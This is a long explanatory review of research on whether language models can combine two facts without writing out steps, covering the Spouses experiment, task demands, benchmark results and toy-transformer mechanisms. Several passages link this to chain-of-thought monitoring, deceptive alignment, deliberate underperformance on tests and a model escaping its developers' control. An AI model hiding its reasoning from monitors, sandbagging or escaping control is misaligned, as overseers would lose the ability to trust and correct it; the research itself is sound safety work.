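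Another difference is exaggerated *salience*. Training on a single subject can make a model bring that subject up where it doesn't belong. One researcher implanted false facts with synthetic documents, the technique behind the false belief about baking cakes at 450°F, and found that the models sometimes mentioned them in largely unrelated conversations. In an informal, unpublished analysis, colleagues then decoded middle-layer activity into words and found traces of the false fact even before anyone had asked a relevant question. The researcher had wanted to test auditing methods on these models, but the facts were so conspicuous that the test was too easy. Mixing generic text into the training data apparently made the facts less salient, and the models still believed them.

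Narrowly trained behaviour may also be *fragile*, meaning that it is less likely to persist when the context changes or to extend to related tasks. Researchers on a project about "password-locked" models trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how many training examples it took to bring the capability back. On a toy task, they found that the fine-tuned version was more fragile than the one trained from scratch. One of them guesses informally that the project therefore underestimated the number of examples needed by a factor of two to ten, and not by more than a hundred.

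These differences don't all weaken a negative result. Fragility does, since a model may fail to combine two facts because it learned them in a brittle form. Salience probably works the other way in most cases. If a fact is so prominent that the model mentions it unprompted, and the model still can't use it in a two-step question, then the trouble is unlikely to be that the fact failed to come to hand. So a critic of a particular failure should say which difference is supposed to have caused it, and in which direction that difference pushes. (Why facts taught by fine-tuning might be harder to combine is the subject of "Why do facts taught by fine-tuning combine less well than facts from pretraining?")

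The same researchers give reasons not to dismiss narrow experiments. One is that a good theory can justify extrapolating from them. Their example is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. The theory suggests that this would occur in any training setting that meets certain conditions, so a narrow demonstration can support a broad conclusion. A theory could in principle also support a claim that a capability is absent. For example, if a model failed because information in a transformer can't travel from a later layer to an earlier one within a single pass, the failure would carry over to every transformer, whatever its training data. A failure that occurred because thirty templates encourage memorising would carry over only to training that also encourages it.

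Some real training is narrow too. Companies let customers fine-tune models on small datasets, and developers' post-training is probably much narrower than pretraining. The Spouses experiment may be close to a direct test for a firm that wants to teach a model its product catalogue from a few thousand question-and-answer pairs. To find out whether the failure also occurs in broader training, researchers can mix their invented facts into a broad body of other text and check whether it persists.

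### What else the test demands

A model can also fail because the test requires something besides the capability in question. Developmental psychologists call these extra requirements *task demands*. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required them to speak would miss that they understand it.

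Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same thing in 13 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding test. For grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding test, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. To answer, the model has to understand the question and report a judgement, as well as know the grammar.

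Models generally did better on the less demanding versions. The gap was mostly larger for smaller models, and this interaction between size and method was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, although only just for grammar (*p* = 0.046). Hu and Frank also tested copies of OLMo 7B saved at ten points during pretraining. The less demanding test showed competence earlier on both abilities they tracked. A researcher who used only the harder test would have concluded that the early copies lacked abilities they already had to some degree.

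A test can place fewer task demands on a model without being more lenient. In Hu and Frank's example, using bigger numbers is a fair way to make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into stories adds a demand for reading comprehension, even if the arithmetic stays the same. They connect their work to earlier attempts, by Firestone and others, to design "species-fair" comparisons between humans and machines, so that neither side faces demands that the other doesn't.

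However, restricting the answer options to make a test less demanding may raise the risk of a spurious success, even though it lowers the risk of a spurious failure. In another of the tasks, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. In the less demanding version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models passed narrowly, but they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither, so the result is weak evidence that they can avoid the tempting answer.

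The Pythia models mostly didn't show the shrinking gap, and Hu and Frank speculate that this is because they had seen roughly a tenth as much training data as the others. If so, model size alone is a poor thing to match on, for the same reason that language skill was in the New York example. Size usually correlates with what matters, but two models of the same size can differ in how much they have learned.

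Hidden task demands are unlikely to explain the Spouses failure. The models passed the single-fact questions, so they understood questions of this form and could produce the names. Measuring the loss on the correct city is also a low-demand test in Hu and Frank's sense, because the model doesn't have to produce the city, and it revealed no hidden knowledge in either of the two models where it could be measured. For those two, anyone defending the capability has to explain the failure by the training or by what the models knew about the people involved.

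### Chimpanzees and what others can see

The setting of a test can matter as much as its format. In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy tested whether chimpanzees understand that other individuals can or can't see things. A chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, one of whom couldn't see it, for example because of a bucket over the head. The chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one whose back was turned, but in most other conditions they begged from both about equally often. These results gave reason to suspect that they didn't understand seeing.

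Brian Hare and colleagues changed the situation in a 2000 study by having a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one, which would normally take whatever it could see. Both animals could see one piece of food, but a barrier hid another piece from the dominant chimpanzee. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often. Hare and colleagues argued that competing for food is closer to chimpanzees' natural social life than begging from a human who might choose to share.

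The second result was strong evidence against the general claim that chimpanzees don't take account of what others see, but the first result still held for begging from humans. The second result also didn't show why the animals had failed before, because several things had changed at once: the partner was now a chimpanzee, it was a rival, and the subject had to walk to the food instead of gesturing for it. Povinelli disputed the success as well, arguing that a low-ranking chimpanzee might have learned to avoid food that a dominant one is facing, without any idea of what the dominant one sees. Researchers needed further experiments to decide between these explanations, and in them they varied the barriers, the partners and what each animal had been able to watch beforehand.

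## What became of the claim that models cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps?

Balesni and colleagues published the Spouses experiment in November 2024 in a paper titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, which they later renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Both versions report that models fail to combine two invented facts that they learned separately. The final version adds an experiment in which a model sometimes combined an invented fact with a natural one, and this success changed the conclusion.

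### From a curse to a caution

In the first version of the paper, the "two-hop curse" was a complete failure to combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues thought it hinted at a fundamental limit on latent reasoning in the models of the time. They thought such a limit would make models easier to monitor, and might also make them less prone to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, because hiding a goal might take latent reasoning.

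In the final version, the team writes that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, although it is unclear how the ability changes with model size. The paper still includes the original failure, but now as a warning that someone who saw only that result might conclude that models can't reason latently, and so trust chain-of-thought monitoring more than they should.

In the first version, the team had already raised the worry that fine-tuning on fictional facts might be fundamentally unlike the way models learn in pretraining, a difference that turned out to matter. They replied that the thirty wordings made the training data more diverse, and that researchers had found an earlier failure, the *reversal curse*, in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. (A model with the reversal curse learns that A is B but can't then work out that B is A.) The reversal curse was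 some evidence that the two-hop failure would carry over as well. But it was a single precedent, and failing to reverse a fact may have a different cause from failing to chain two of them.

In the final version, Balesni and colleagues also advise safety researchers to move beyond two-hop questions. They would rather see a model attempt a realistic task while another model monitors its chain of thought, to test whether the monitor catches misbehaviour. In an online discussion of the paper, another researcher defended the simpler experiments, arguing that results showing that models learn from data differently from people are useful, and that one disappointing search doesn't mean there are no more to find. One of the paper's authors conceded that the team might have over-updated, because they had expected something like the reversal curse and didn't get it.

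### Two invented facts, learned separately

The format of the test is unlikely to explain the basic failure. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose weights are public, the researchers restricted outputs to cities that were answers somewhere in the test, so a model couldn't fail by refusing or by writing a whole sentence. Each question also came with twenty solved examples from the training data.

The mixture of training items doesn't seem to be the cause either. The team trained Llama 3 8B on two reduced mixtures, one without the written-out solutions and one with only the single facts. Both times, the model recalled the single facts about as well as before but did much worse on two-hop questions, even when it could write out the steps. Its direct answers were at chance with every mixture.

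The result for GPT-4o is somewhat weaker evidence than the others. When the models wrote out their steps, GPT-4o unexpectedly did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the cause, because earlier work found that new knowledge taught through it generalized less well in GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o had learned the facts in a less usable form.

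The team then tried two repairs, and neither worked. One was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to store the marriages in lower layers than the birthplaces. The first experiment had already shown that storing the facts in the wrong order couldn't fully explain the failure. If training scatters facts evenly across the layers, the marriage will be in a lower layer than the birthplace about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50% without any repair.

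To force the order, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B the marriages by updating only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces by updating only layers 12 to 24, and then the two-hop questions by updating all the layers. They went through these stages twice so that the model would not forget the earlier material. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in writing, although it could still do both to some extent. Its failure on the direct questions is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure would be in a model with perfect recall.

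The other fix was meant to stop the training from rewarding memorised answers as much as worked-out ones. The team added a second objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse as an intermediate step. At the last token of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse", the internal state after layer 10 (of 32) had to predict the name Hay or, in another version, resemble the model's own vector for that name.

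The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the held-out ones, where the internal state was close to chance at indicating the spouse. This makes the failure hard to interpret. If the model had represented Hay and still missed Showing, the trouble would have been in the second step. Since it didn't represent Hay, the experiment never got as far as testing the second step. (The added objective also did nothing to encourage the second step, as the team acknowledged.)

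These experiments support the recipe claim. When the two facts came from separate training items, direct answers stayed at chance across four models, three mixtures and two attempted fixes.

### When the facts share a document

Accuracy without written-out steps rose when Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birthplace always appeared in the same training document. Pretraining documents usually contain other material too, so Balesni and colleagues put other text between the two facts. Adding that Russ loves bouldering and that Hay is slightly taller made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples cut accuracy to about 5%, and adding facts about ten cut it to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower for the right city.

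In the online discussion, a researcher objected that the model might have produced these results without combining facts. It might have learned only that the name Russ goes with the cities in a particular document, which would also produce some correct answers when other couples are present, and a loss better than chance. The researcher suggested comparing the model with one that picks at random from the names in the right document. A co-author agreed that success in this setup probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished the team had made the comparison.

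The same researcher reran the version with three other couples and got about 25% instead of 5%, apparently because of a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The researcher became much more confident that the model was really combining facts. But a document about four couples names four cities, so a model that had learned only which cities appear with Russ would be right a quarter of the time. If the other couples change from one document to the next, such a model could do even better, because Showing would be the only city that always appears with Russ.

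The researcher also proposed a better test, which is to count how often the model names a wrong city from the right document. If the model were choosing at random among the document's four cities, it should name a wrong one three times as often as the right one.

Whatever the explanation, the rerun shows how much results can vary between runs. The 5% was an average over three seeds, and the author who replied confirmed that the variance was high. Even three failed runs can't rule out that as many as 63% of random seeds would succeed, by the formula used above for repeated failures of whole setups. A fluke is less likely in the main experiment, where the facts were in separate items, because four models gave the same result.

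Llama 3 8B's partial success with both facts in the prompt, as noted earlier, didn't require it to retrieve anything from its weights.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

In the experiment that changed the conclusion, the model had to retrieve both facts from its weights, but only one of them was new. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B, which already knew who created Python, that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. They then asked it who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

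The team built 17 datasets of this kind, with different types of bridge entity and answer. Direct accuracy averaged about 20% but varied a lot between datasets. Some answers, such as years, are easier to guess, so the researchers also checked the loss, as they had done for the cities. One of them later wrote that they hadn't meant to give the impression that latent two-hop reasoning "just works", and agreed that it is unreliable.

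This accuracy refutes the general claim that models cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps. It doesn't prove that the model succeeded because the second fact was natural, since the training also changed. In the earlier experiments, the open models went through the data once, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for Llama 3 8B. In the mixed experiment, Llama 3 8B went through the data twenty times, at a learning rate about thirteen times lower. Training on the Spouses triplets with the mixed experiment's settings would distinguish between the two explanations.

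These questions always put the invented fact before the natural one, and there is reason to think the order matters. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small, eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about invented symbols. Some facts also appeared inside two-hop training questions, while others appeared only on their own.

After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-hop questions, even when the first fact had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long the training went on.

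This pattern fits both results from Balesni and colleagues. In the Spouses data, Hay's birthplace appeared only on its own, and the model failed. Python's creator was probably the second step of many questions and sentences in pretraining, and the model sometimes succeeded there. The match is only suggestive, because a toy model of symbols is very different from Llama 3 8B. But the toy model had no pretraining for the new facts to differ from, which suggests that the failure isn't peculiar to fine-tuning. The section "Why do facts taught by fine-tuning combine less well than facts from pretraining?" covers the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues propose.

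### Questions about the real world

Researchers had been asking two-hop questions about natural facts for years before the Spouses experiment, with mixed results. Press and colleagues (2023) found that several models had a large *compositionality gap*, their term for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both of the single questions. In 2024, an earlier study led by Yang found that success varied greatly between subjects. Biran and colleagues (2024) looked inside models and found that many identified the bridge entity but didn't use it in later layers.

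Some of these successes might be spurious, so they did not settle the matter. When Yang and colleagues later filtered out questions that allowed shortcuts, memory turned out to explain much of the earlier success, though Balesni and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that it did not explain all of it.

Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions collected by Biran and colleagues. They sampled 1,500 questions for each model and counted only those for which the model could recall both facts. They also dropped questions that the model could answer with part of the question missing, such as the name the question starts from. Many models got nothing right in most categories when they had to answer without writing out the steps.

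In the first version of the paper, the team took this as further support for the curse. The final version gives more weight to the possibility that the models had memorised the correct answers, and to signs that larger models were closing the gap. The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because some categories probably contained only a few questions once the researchers had divided 1,500 questions into many categories and discarded the unsuitable ones. A model with a fair amount of ability could still get every one of a few questions wrong.

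In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published results from a dataset designed to make memory and guessing less useful. Most of the questions have a number as an intermediate step. For example, one asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Few documents are likely to mention rubidium together with that writer. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model might treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

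As a check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. The questions were therefore fair and the model knew the facts. The direct answers were much less accurate:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. GPT-4's score on two hops was low but above the guessing rate, so it probably had a weak form of the capability. Someone who tried twenty of the two-hop questions on GPT-4 would have had a 13% chance of seeing no correct answers, and could then easily have concluded that it lacked the capability.

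The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 300. Without the count, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions correctly and Opus 4 answered 17%. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

Gemini's results are also harder to interpret because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's reply for it, giving it twenty solved examples and counting any response that included reasoning as wrong. This could have lowered the scores by putting the model in an unfamiliar situation, or raised them if the model sometimes reasoned in writing and the service relaying its replies left that reasoning out.

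Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. With hidden reasoning, Gemini should have done well on four-hop questions, and it didn't. Its replies were also capped at 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and raising the cap made little difference. Opus 4 scored well above the guessing rate, so the case against the claim that models in general lack this ability doesn't depend on Gemini.

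### Uranium, Euler and a prediction market

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned this prediction into questions on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions. One, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, was whether by 2026 a model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death.

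The rules required the model to be recognizably a transformer and to give the answer without writing out any steps. They barred training it on similar combinations of facts or putting examples of them in the prompt. The model also had to answer correctly at *temperature* 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable token.

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got the sum right all 128 times, and Opus 4.5 did so without any examples in the prompt. Greenblatt ran these tests at temperature 1, which makes a model's output more random than at temperature 0, so both models would almost certainly get the sum right at temperature 0 too.

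The model can retrieve the two numbers in this question independently and then add them, so it isn't really a two-hop question. In contrast, the model can't look up Hay's birthplace before it has identified Hay. Gao's harder question does need a chain. It asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model has to finish the sum before it can find the element. Gemini 3 Pro got this right about 80% of the time with the meaningless count and 20% without it. Opus 4.5 got it wrong all 128 times.

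The same gap appeared in larger sets of similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% on sums and 36% when it had to turn the sum into an element. With the question repeated five times in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored about 86% on sums and 7% when it had to turn the sum into an element.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes. The verdict is clearer for the sum, because the harder result relied on example questions in the prompt, which Gao's rules probably exclude. (Greenblatt also found a prompt without them that kept Gemini from reasoning on the harder question.)

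Traders on Manifold were less sure, and the question about the sum is still open there with a 49% chance of yes. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Subramani noted that a market of Gao's was still unresolved at 68%, although it should have closed at the end of 2025. Subramani suggested that Gao might not have got round to resolving it, or that the result might be hard to verify. Subramani didn't recall compelling evidence that any model before Astra could do the task, and thought it might be hard to keep Claude models from reasoning.

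### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

Astra's own results are much harder to doubt. Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each one at least twenty times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on every question.

The most informative questions extend one chain a step at a time. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it:

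| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a model that had only memorised a lucky guess should do about equally well on each. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew, as one would expect if it had to work through the links, though the drop from 70% to 62% could easily be noise with 50 attempts per question. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The study is informal, and repeated attempts don't make up for having only 24 questions.

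Other work has found similar results. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and found that newer models could solve steadily harder problems without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applied most of the same tests to Astra. On a task that chains up to ten lookups, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%.

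Some of this may be due to Astra's unusual design. A *looped* transformer runs the same layers more than once before producing a token, so a fact it retrieves late in one pass can guide a search in the early layers on the next. Subramani came to think that looping is a large advantage for hidden reasoning, and was unconvinced by OpenAI's explanation that the model is simply more intelligent. Sebastian Raschka, writing soon after the release, still treated parts of the architecture as rumour.

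The small experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the idea some support. When they looped their toy transformer, it also learned to answer the questions that the ordinary version never learned to answer, including those where both facts had appeared only on their own. If the same holds for large models, Astra might be able to answer the Spouses questions, but neither Subramani nor *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested facts that Astra had learned by fine-tuning.

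### Which "cannot" is left

The general claim that models cannot combine two facts without writing out the steps is false, because models did so in the experiment with one natural fact. The claim is also false when limited to invented facts. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary toy transformer could combine two invented facts if each had already appeared in other two-hop questions.

Whether the claim is true depends on the model and the facts. As a general claim about Llama 3 8B, it is false. The evidence for GPT-4o is less direct, because its correct answers about the real world may come from memory, but it would be surprising if GPT-4o lacked an ability that a much smaller model has. It is still possible that neither model could combine two facts it had learned only through fine-tuning, however good the training. Nobody has shown this, because the failed experiments covered only a narrow range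 of training methods.

The claim still stands for models trained on two invented facts that appear only in separate question-and-answer items. The results of the original runs were never in dispute, but the broader claim about this way of training might still prove false. The researcher who reran the shared-document experiment expects larger and more diverse training data to produce fairly consistent two-hop reasoning, and one of the paper's authors thought there might be a threshold of diversity below which it doesn't develop. Both tried teaching the single facts first and the two-hop examples afterwards, and reported that it didn't help.

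The surviving claim offers little reassurance for monitoring, because a model planning something harmful would mostly rely on natural facts and on whatever is in its prompt, and models have been able to combine those. It is more useful to ask how many steps a harmful plan would take. Subramani guesses that a model could deliberately underperform on a test in a simple way with at most about three hidden steps, but would need a great many to escape its developers' control.

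## Why do facts taught by fine-tuning combine less well than facts from pretraining?

How far the Spouses failure generalizes depends on whether the transformer's layers or fine-tuning causes it. There is evidence for both. Some of the clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts, so a difference between pretraining and fine-tuning can't explain their failures.

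The layers could make the two facts hard to combine because Hay, the bridge entity, appears in a different place in the two-hop question than in training. A model learns whom Russ married by producing the name Hay as output, and learns where Hay was born by reading the name as input at the first layer. In the two-hop question, Hay exists only as a pattern of activity partway through the network, once the model has worked out whom Russ married. The remaining layers have to get from that pattern to Showing, and fine-tuning on the two separate facts may never have trained them to do so. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the model can then read Hay's name as input.

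### Three ways to answer a two-hop question

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, asked how small transformers answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" They compared three procedures:

- A *lookup table* stores the answer to every two-hop question separately.
- *Two functions* split the work. One, in the lower layers, finds Bob's mother. The other, higher up, holds a second copy of the facts and finds her boss.
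- *One reused function* stores each fact once and applies the same lookup twice.

Johnston and colleagues believe an ordinary transformer can't use the last of these in a single pass, because the result of the first lookup can't return to the earlier layers that hold the facts.

The procedures need very different amounts of storage. Picking out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 9.97 bits for 1,000 people. If each person has 17 relations (mother, boss, best friend and so on), the sums are as follows:

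| Procedure | Answers to store | Storage in bits | When it can answer a new two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 × 17 × 17 = 289,000 | About 2.9 million | Never |
| Two functions | 2 × 1,000 × 17 = 34,000 | About 339,000 | If other two-hop questions used the first fact as a first hop and the second fact as a second hop |
| One reused function | 1,000 × 17 = 17,000 | About 169,000 | Whenever the model knows both facts |

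(The full formulas also count the people's names and four other attributes, such as birth city.)

The last column gives a way to tell the procedures apart. Johnston and colleagues taught their models every individual fact, but removed certain kinds of two-hop question from the training data. In one version, they removed every two-hop question that passed through particular people. The models could answer new combinations of hops they had practised in other two-hop questions, but could not answer any question when the researchers had systematically removed a component of either hop. This is what two functions would produce, and it means the model has to learn each fact twice, once for each position.

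The storage measurements support the same conclusion. Earlier work found that a transformer can memorise at most about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the lookup table above needs about 1.4 million parameters and the two functions need about 170,000. Johnston and colleagues calculated how much information each of their models would have to store under each procedure to answer as well as it did. The results fitted the 2-bit limit far better when they assumed two functions than when they assumed any other procedure. When the models wrote out their steps, they did better than they could have if they stored each fact twice, and approached the limit for storing each fact once.

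I would put more weight on the held-out questions than on the storage estimate.

The models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single-fact questions, so the 2-bit limit is approximate. Johnston and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect information in a model's internal activity, and could not find the bridge entity even in the models that generalized.

The same arithmetic explains why training on the Spouses data did little to favor combining facts. With 17 relations, two functions need less than an eighth of the storage of a lookup table, because each stored fact is used in many questions. In the Spouses data, each birthplace is used in at most one two-hop question. Storing "Russ's spouse: Showing" takes as much space as storing a second copy of "Hay: Showing", so a model saves no space by learning to compose. Johnston and colleagues saw a more extreme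 version of this when they cut the number of relations from 17 to 4. Their small models used up their capacity on two-hop answers, barely learned the single facts and answered no held-out questions.

### A second copy in the upper layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had earlier traced where the second copy is stored. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about invented entities, together with two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and up to then it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about those entities. When they trained it for about 50 times as long, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a kind of late generalization called *grokking*. But two-hop accuracy on the remaining 5% of facts, which the model had seen only on their own, stayed at zero even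 after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states of the model and checked whether its answer changed. They found that the lower layers identified the bridge entity by about layer 5, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. They argue that the upper layers hold only facts that have served as a second hop, because nothing in training rewards storing copies of other facts there.

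Storage also helps explain why grokking takes so long. The model memorises the two-hop answers first, and then a standard penalty on large weights slowly favours combining the single facts, which needs less storage. The more two-hop facts there are for each single fact, the more storage this saves. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data, while the total amount of data made little difference. The Spouses data has one two-hop fact for every two single facts it draws on, and the open models went through it once.

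If fine-tuned facts combine poorly because one lookup has to follow another, the problem should disappear when the model can do both lookups in parallel. Wang and colleagues tested this with comparisons, such as which of two entities is older. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can retrieve both, and the model needs to store each fact only once. The model again needed long training, but it could then also compare entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts. This strongly supports their account, because the researchers hadn't made the facts any more familiar. It suggests that a fine-tuned model could learn to say which of two invented people is older even if it couldn't chain two facts about them. Similarly, with natural facts, Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at adding two retrieved numbers than at naming the element that corresponds to the sum.

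High accuracy after long training doesn't prove that a model looks facts up in sequence. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share parameters between layers, and found that a model can grok, or begin to generalize long after it has fit its training data, without forming a circuit for sequential lookup. A model can also form that circuit without grokking.

### Why single facts don't reach the upper layers

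Zhang and colleagues' toy transformer failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own. They explain that the second copy doesn't form because the lower layers already retrieve Showing when the model processes "Hay was born in". The upper layers receive a state that represents Showing and only have to convert it into the right word, so they aren't trained to retrieve Showing from Hay.

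Two measurements support this. A single matrix multiplication reproduced the upper layers' computation almost exactly for single facts, but much less closely for two-hop questions. When the researchers stopped the upper layers from reading the named entity's position, the model still answered most single-fact questions, but the equivalent block on two-hop questions reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

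The researchers then tried to repair the supposed fault directly. They trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, feeding in internal states for the entity and the relation instead of words. Accuracy on the previously failed questions rose substantially, although this training contained no two-hop examples. This is better evidence for the explanation than the measurements are, because single facts and two-hop questions could differ in many ways, and the repair changed the one that the explanation names.

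Zhang and colleagues also explain why the first fact can be new even when the second can't. They took the internal state that one fact produced for a bridge entity and replaced it with the state that another fact produced for the same entity. The swap ruined the answer early in training but not later, so the model had learned to represent the entity in the same way whichever fact led to it. This took longer for facts that had appeared only on their own, and happened at about the time the model began to use them as first hops. Johnston and colleagues did not see this success with new first hops, and it isn't clear which difference between the two setups explains why.

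This account may also explain why training the Spouses birthplaces into higher layers didn't help. Those layers learned about Showing from text that named Hay. In the two-hop question, they would have received the state the model produces when it infers Hay. If that state differs from the one produced by the written name, the model could fail to use the fact even with it stored in the right layers. Balesni and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by making the inferred state resemble the name's own vector, but this worked only for the people in the two-hop training questions.

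### Does looping solve it?

A looped transformer needs only one copy of each fact because it runs the same layers again. Zhang and colleagues tested a looped model on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training. The model scored 97% when the first fact had appeared in two-hop questions and 84% when neither fact had. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, two looped architectures scored between 62% and 79% in these two conditions.

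*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that looping isn't always enough. Its plain looped model never answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had not served as a bridge in training. This is probably because the model was trained on only two or four two-hop sentences per single fact, while Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) used about seven. So even if GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, it might fail on the Spouses questions.

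Zhang and Chen therefore designed looped models that should need less practice. They propose three conditions for success:

- Both hops use the computation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge entity enters the second hop in the same form as an entity named in the text.
- The model can't simply copy an answer that it worked out in the first pass, since copying would remove the need to practise the lookup in the second.

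To meet the second condition, Zhang and Chen's models convert the best guess at the bridge back into the vector the word would have as an input. When trained to predict only the answers, two of the three designs answered nearly all questions about unpractised bridges.

They then removed the conversion from one of these designs and passed on the internal state unchanged. As they had predicted, the model failed, with accuracy falling from about 99% to 2%. It still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions, so it had found the equivalent of Hay but couldn't use it. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that the difference between an output and an input matters.

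Real language models learn to predict every token, not just answers, and this also affected the results. Trained that way, the same design reached an average peak accuracy of 78% on unpractised bridges, then fell to 49%. It still recalled every individual fact and usually found the bridge, so the loss was in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen found that the decline came largely from having to predict the other words in two-hop sentences, but they don't know how this damages the lookup.

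An experimenter who tested only the finished model could therefore miss a capability the model had earlier, and testing the single facts would not reveal the mistake. This probably didn't happen to Llama 3 8B in the main Spouses experiment, because it went through the data only once, while Zhang and Chen's models went through theirs 3,000 times. The risk is greater for anyone who responds to a failure by training longer.

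### Composed sentences in the training text

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment using biographies written in English instead of symbols such as "entity 12". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For only half of the people, the pretraining text also included composed statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the people in that half.

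Without composed statements, a model could know 97% of the single facts and answer about 1% of the two-hop questions. The best of nine ways of adding composed statements raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the first group whose two-hop questions the model had not seen in fine-tuning. Two-hop accuracy stayed at about 1% for the second group, although the model still knew 82% of the single facts about them. Three-hop accuracy was about 1% for both groups.

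Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in composed contexts during training. The failures support this for models of the sizes they tested (the effect of size is covered in "Do failures in small or older models persist in larger and newer ones?"). The 76% is harder to interpret because, although the questions were new in fine-tuning, the pretraining text had stated facts of exactly this kind. A model that remembers the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend and Ashford can answer without identifying the friend.

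Some of the other results make memory a likely explanation. Statements that named the friend, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", left accuracy at 2% when used alone, even though they state both links. In the best condition, the model answered 76% of all the two-hop questions, but only 60% of those for which it knew both single facts. If it were combining facts, it should have done better when it knew both. At least part of the 76% may therefore be spurious, in which case the study is better evidence of when composition fails than of what produces it.

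### Facts that a model can state but not build on

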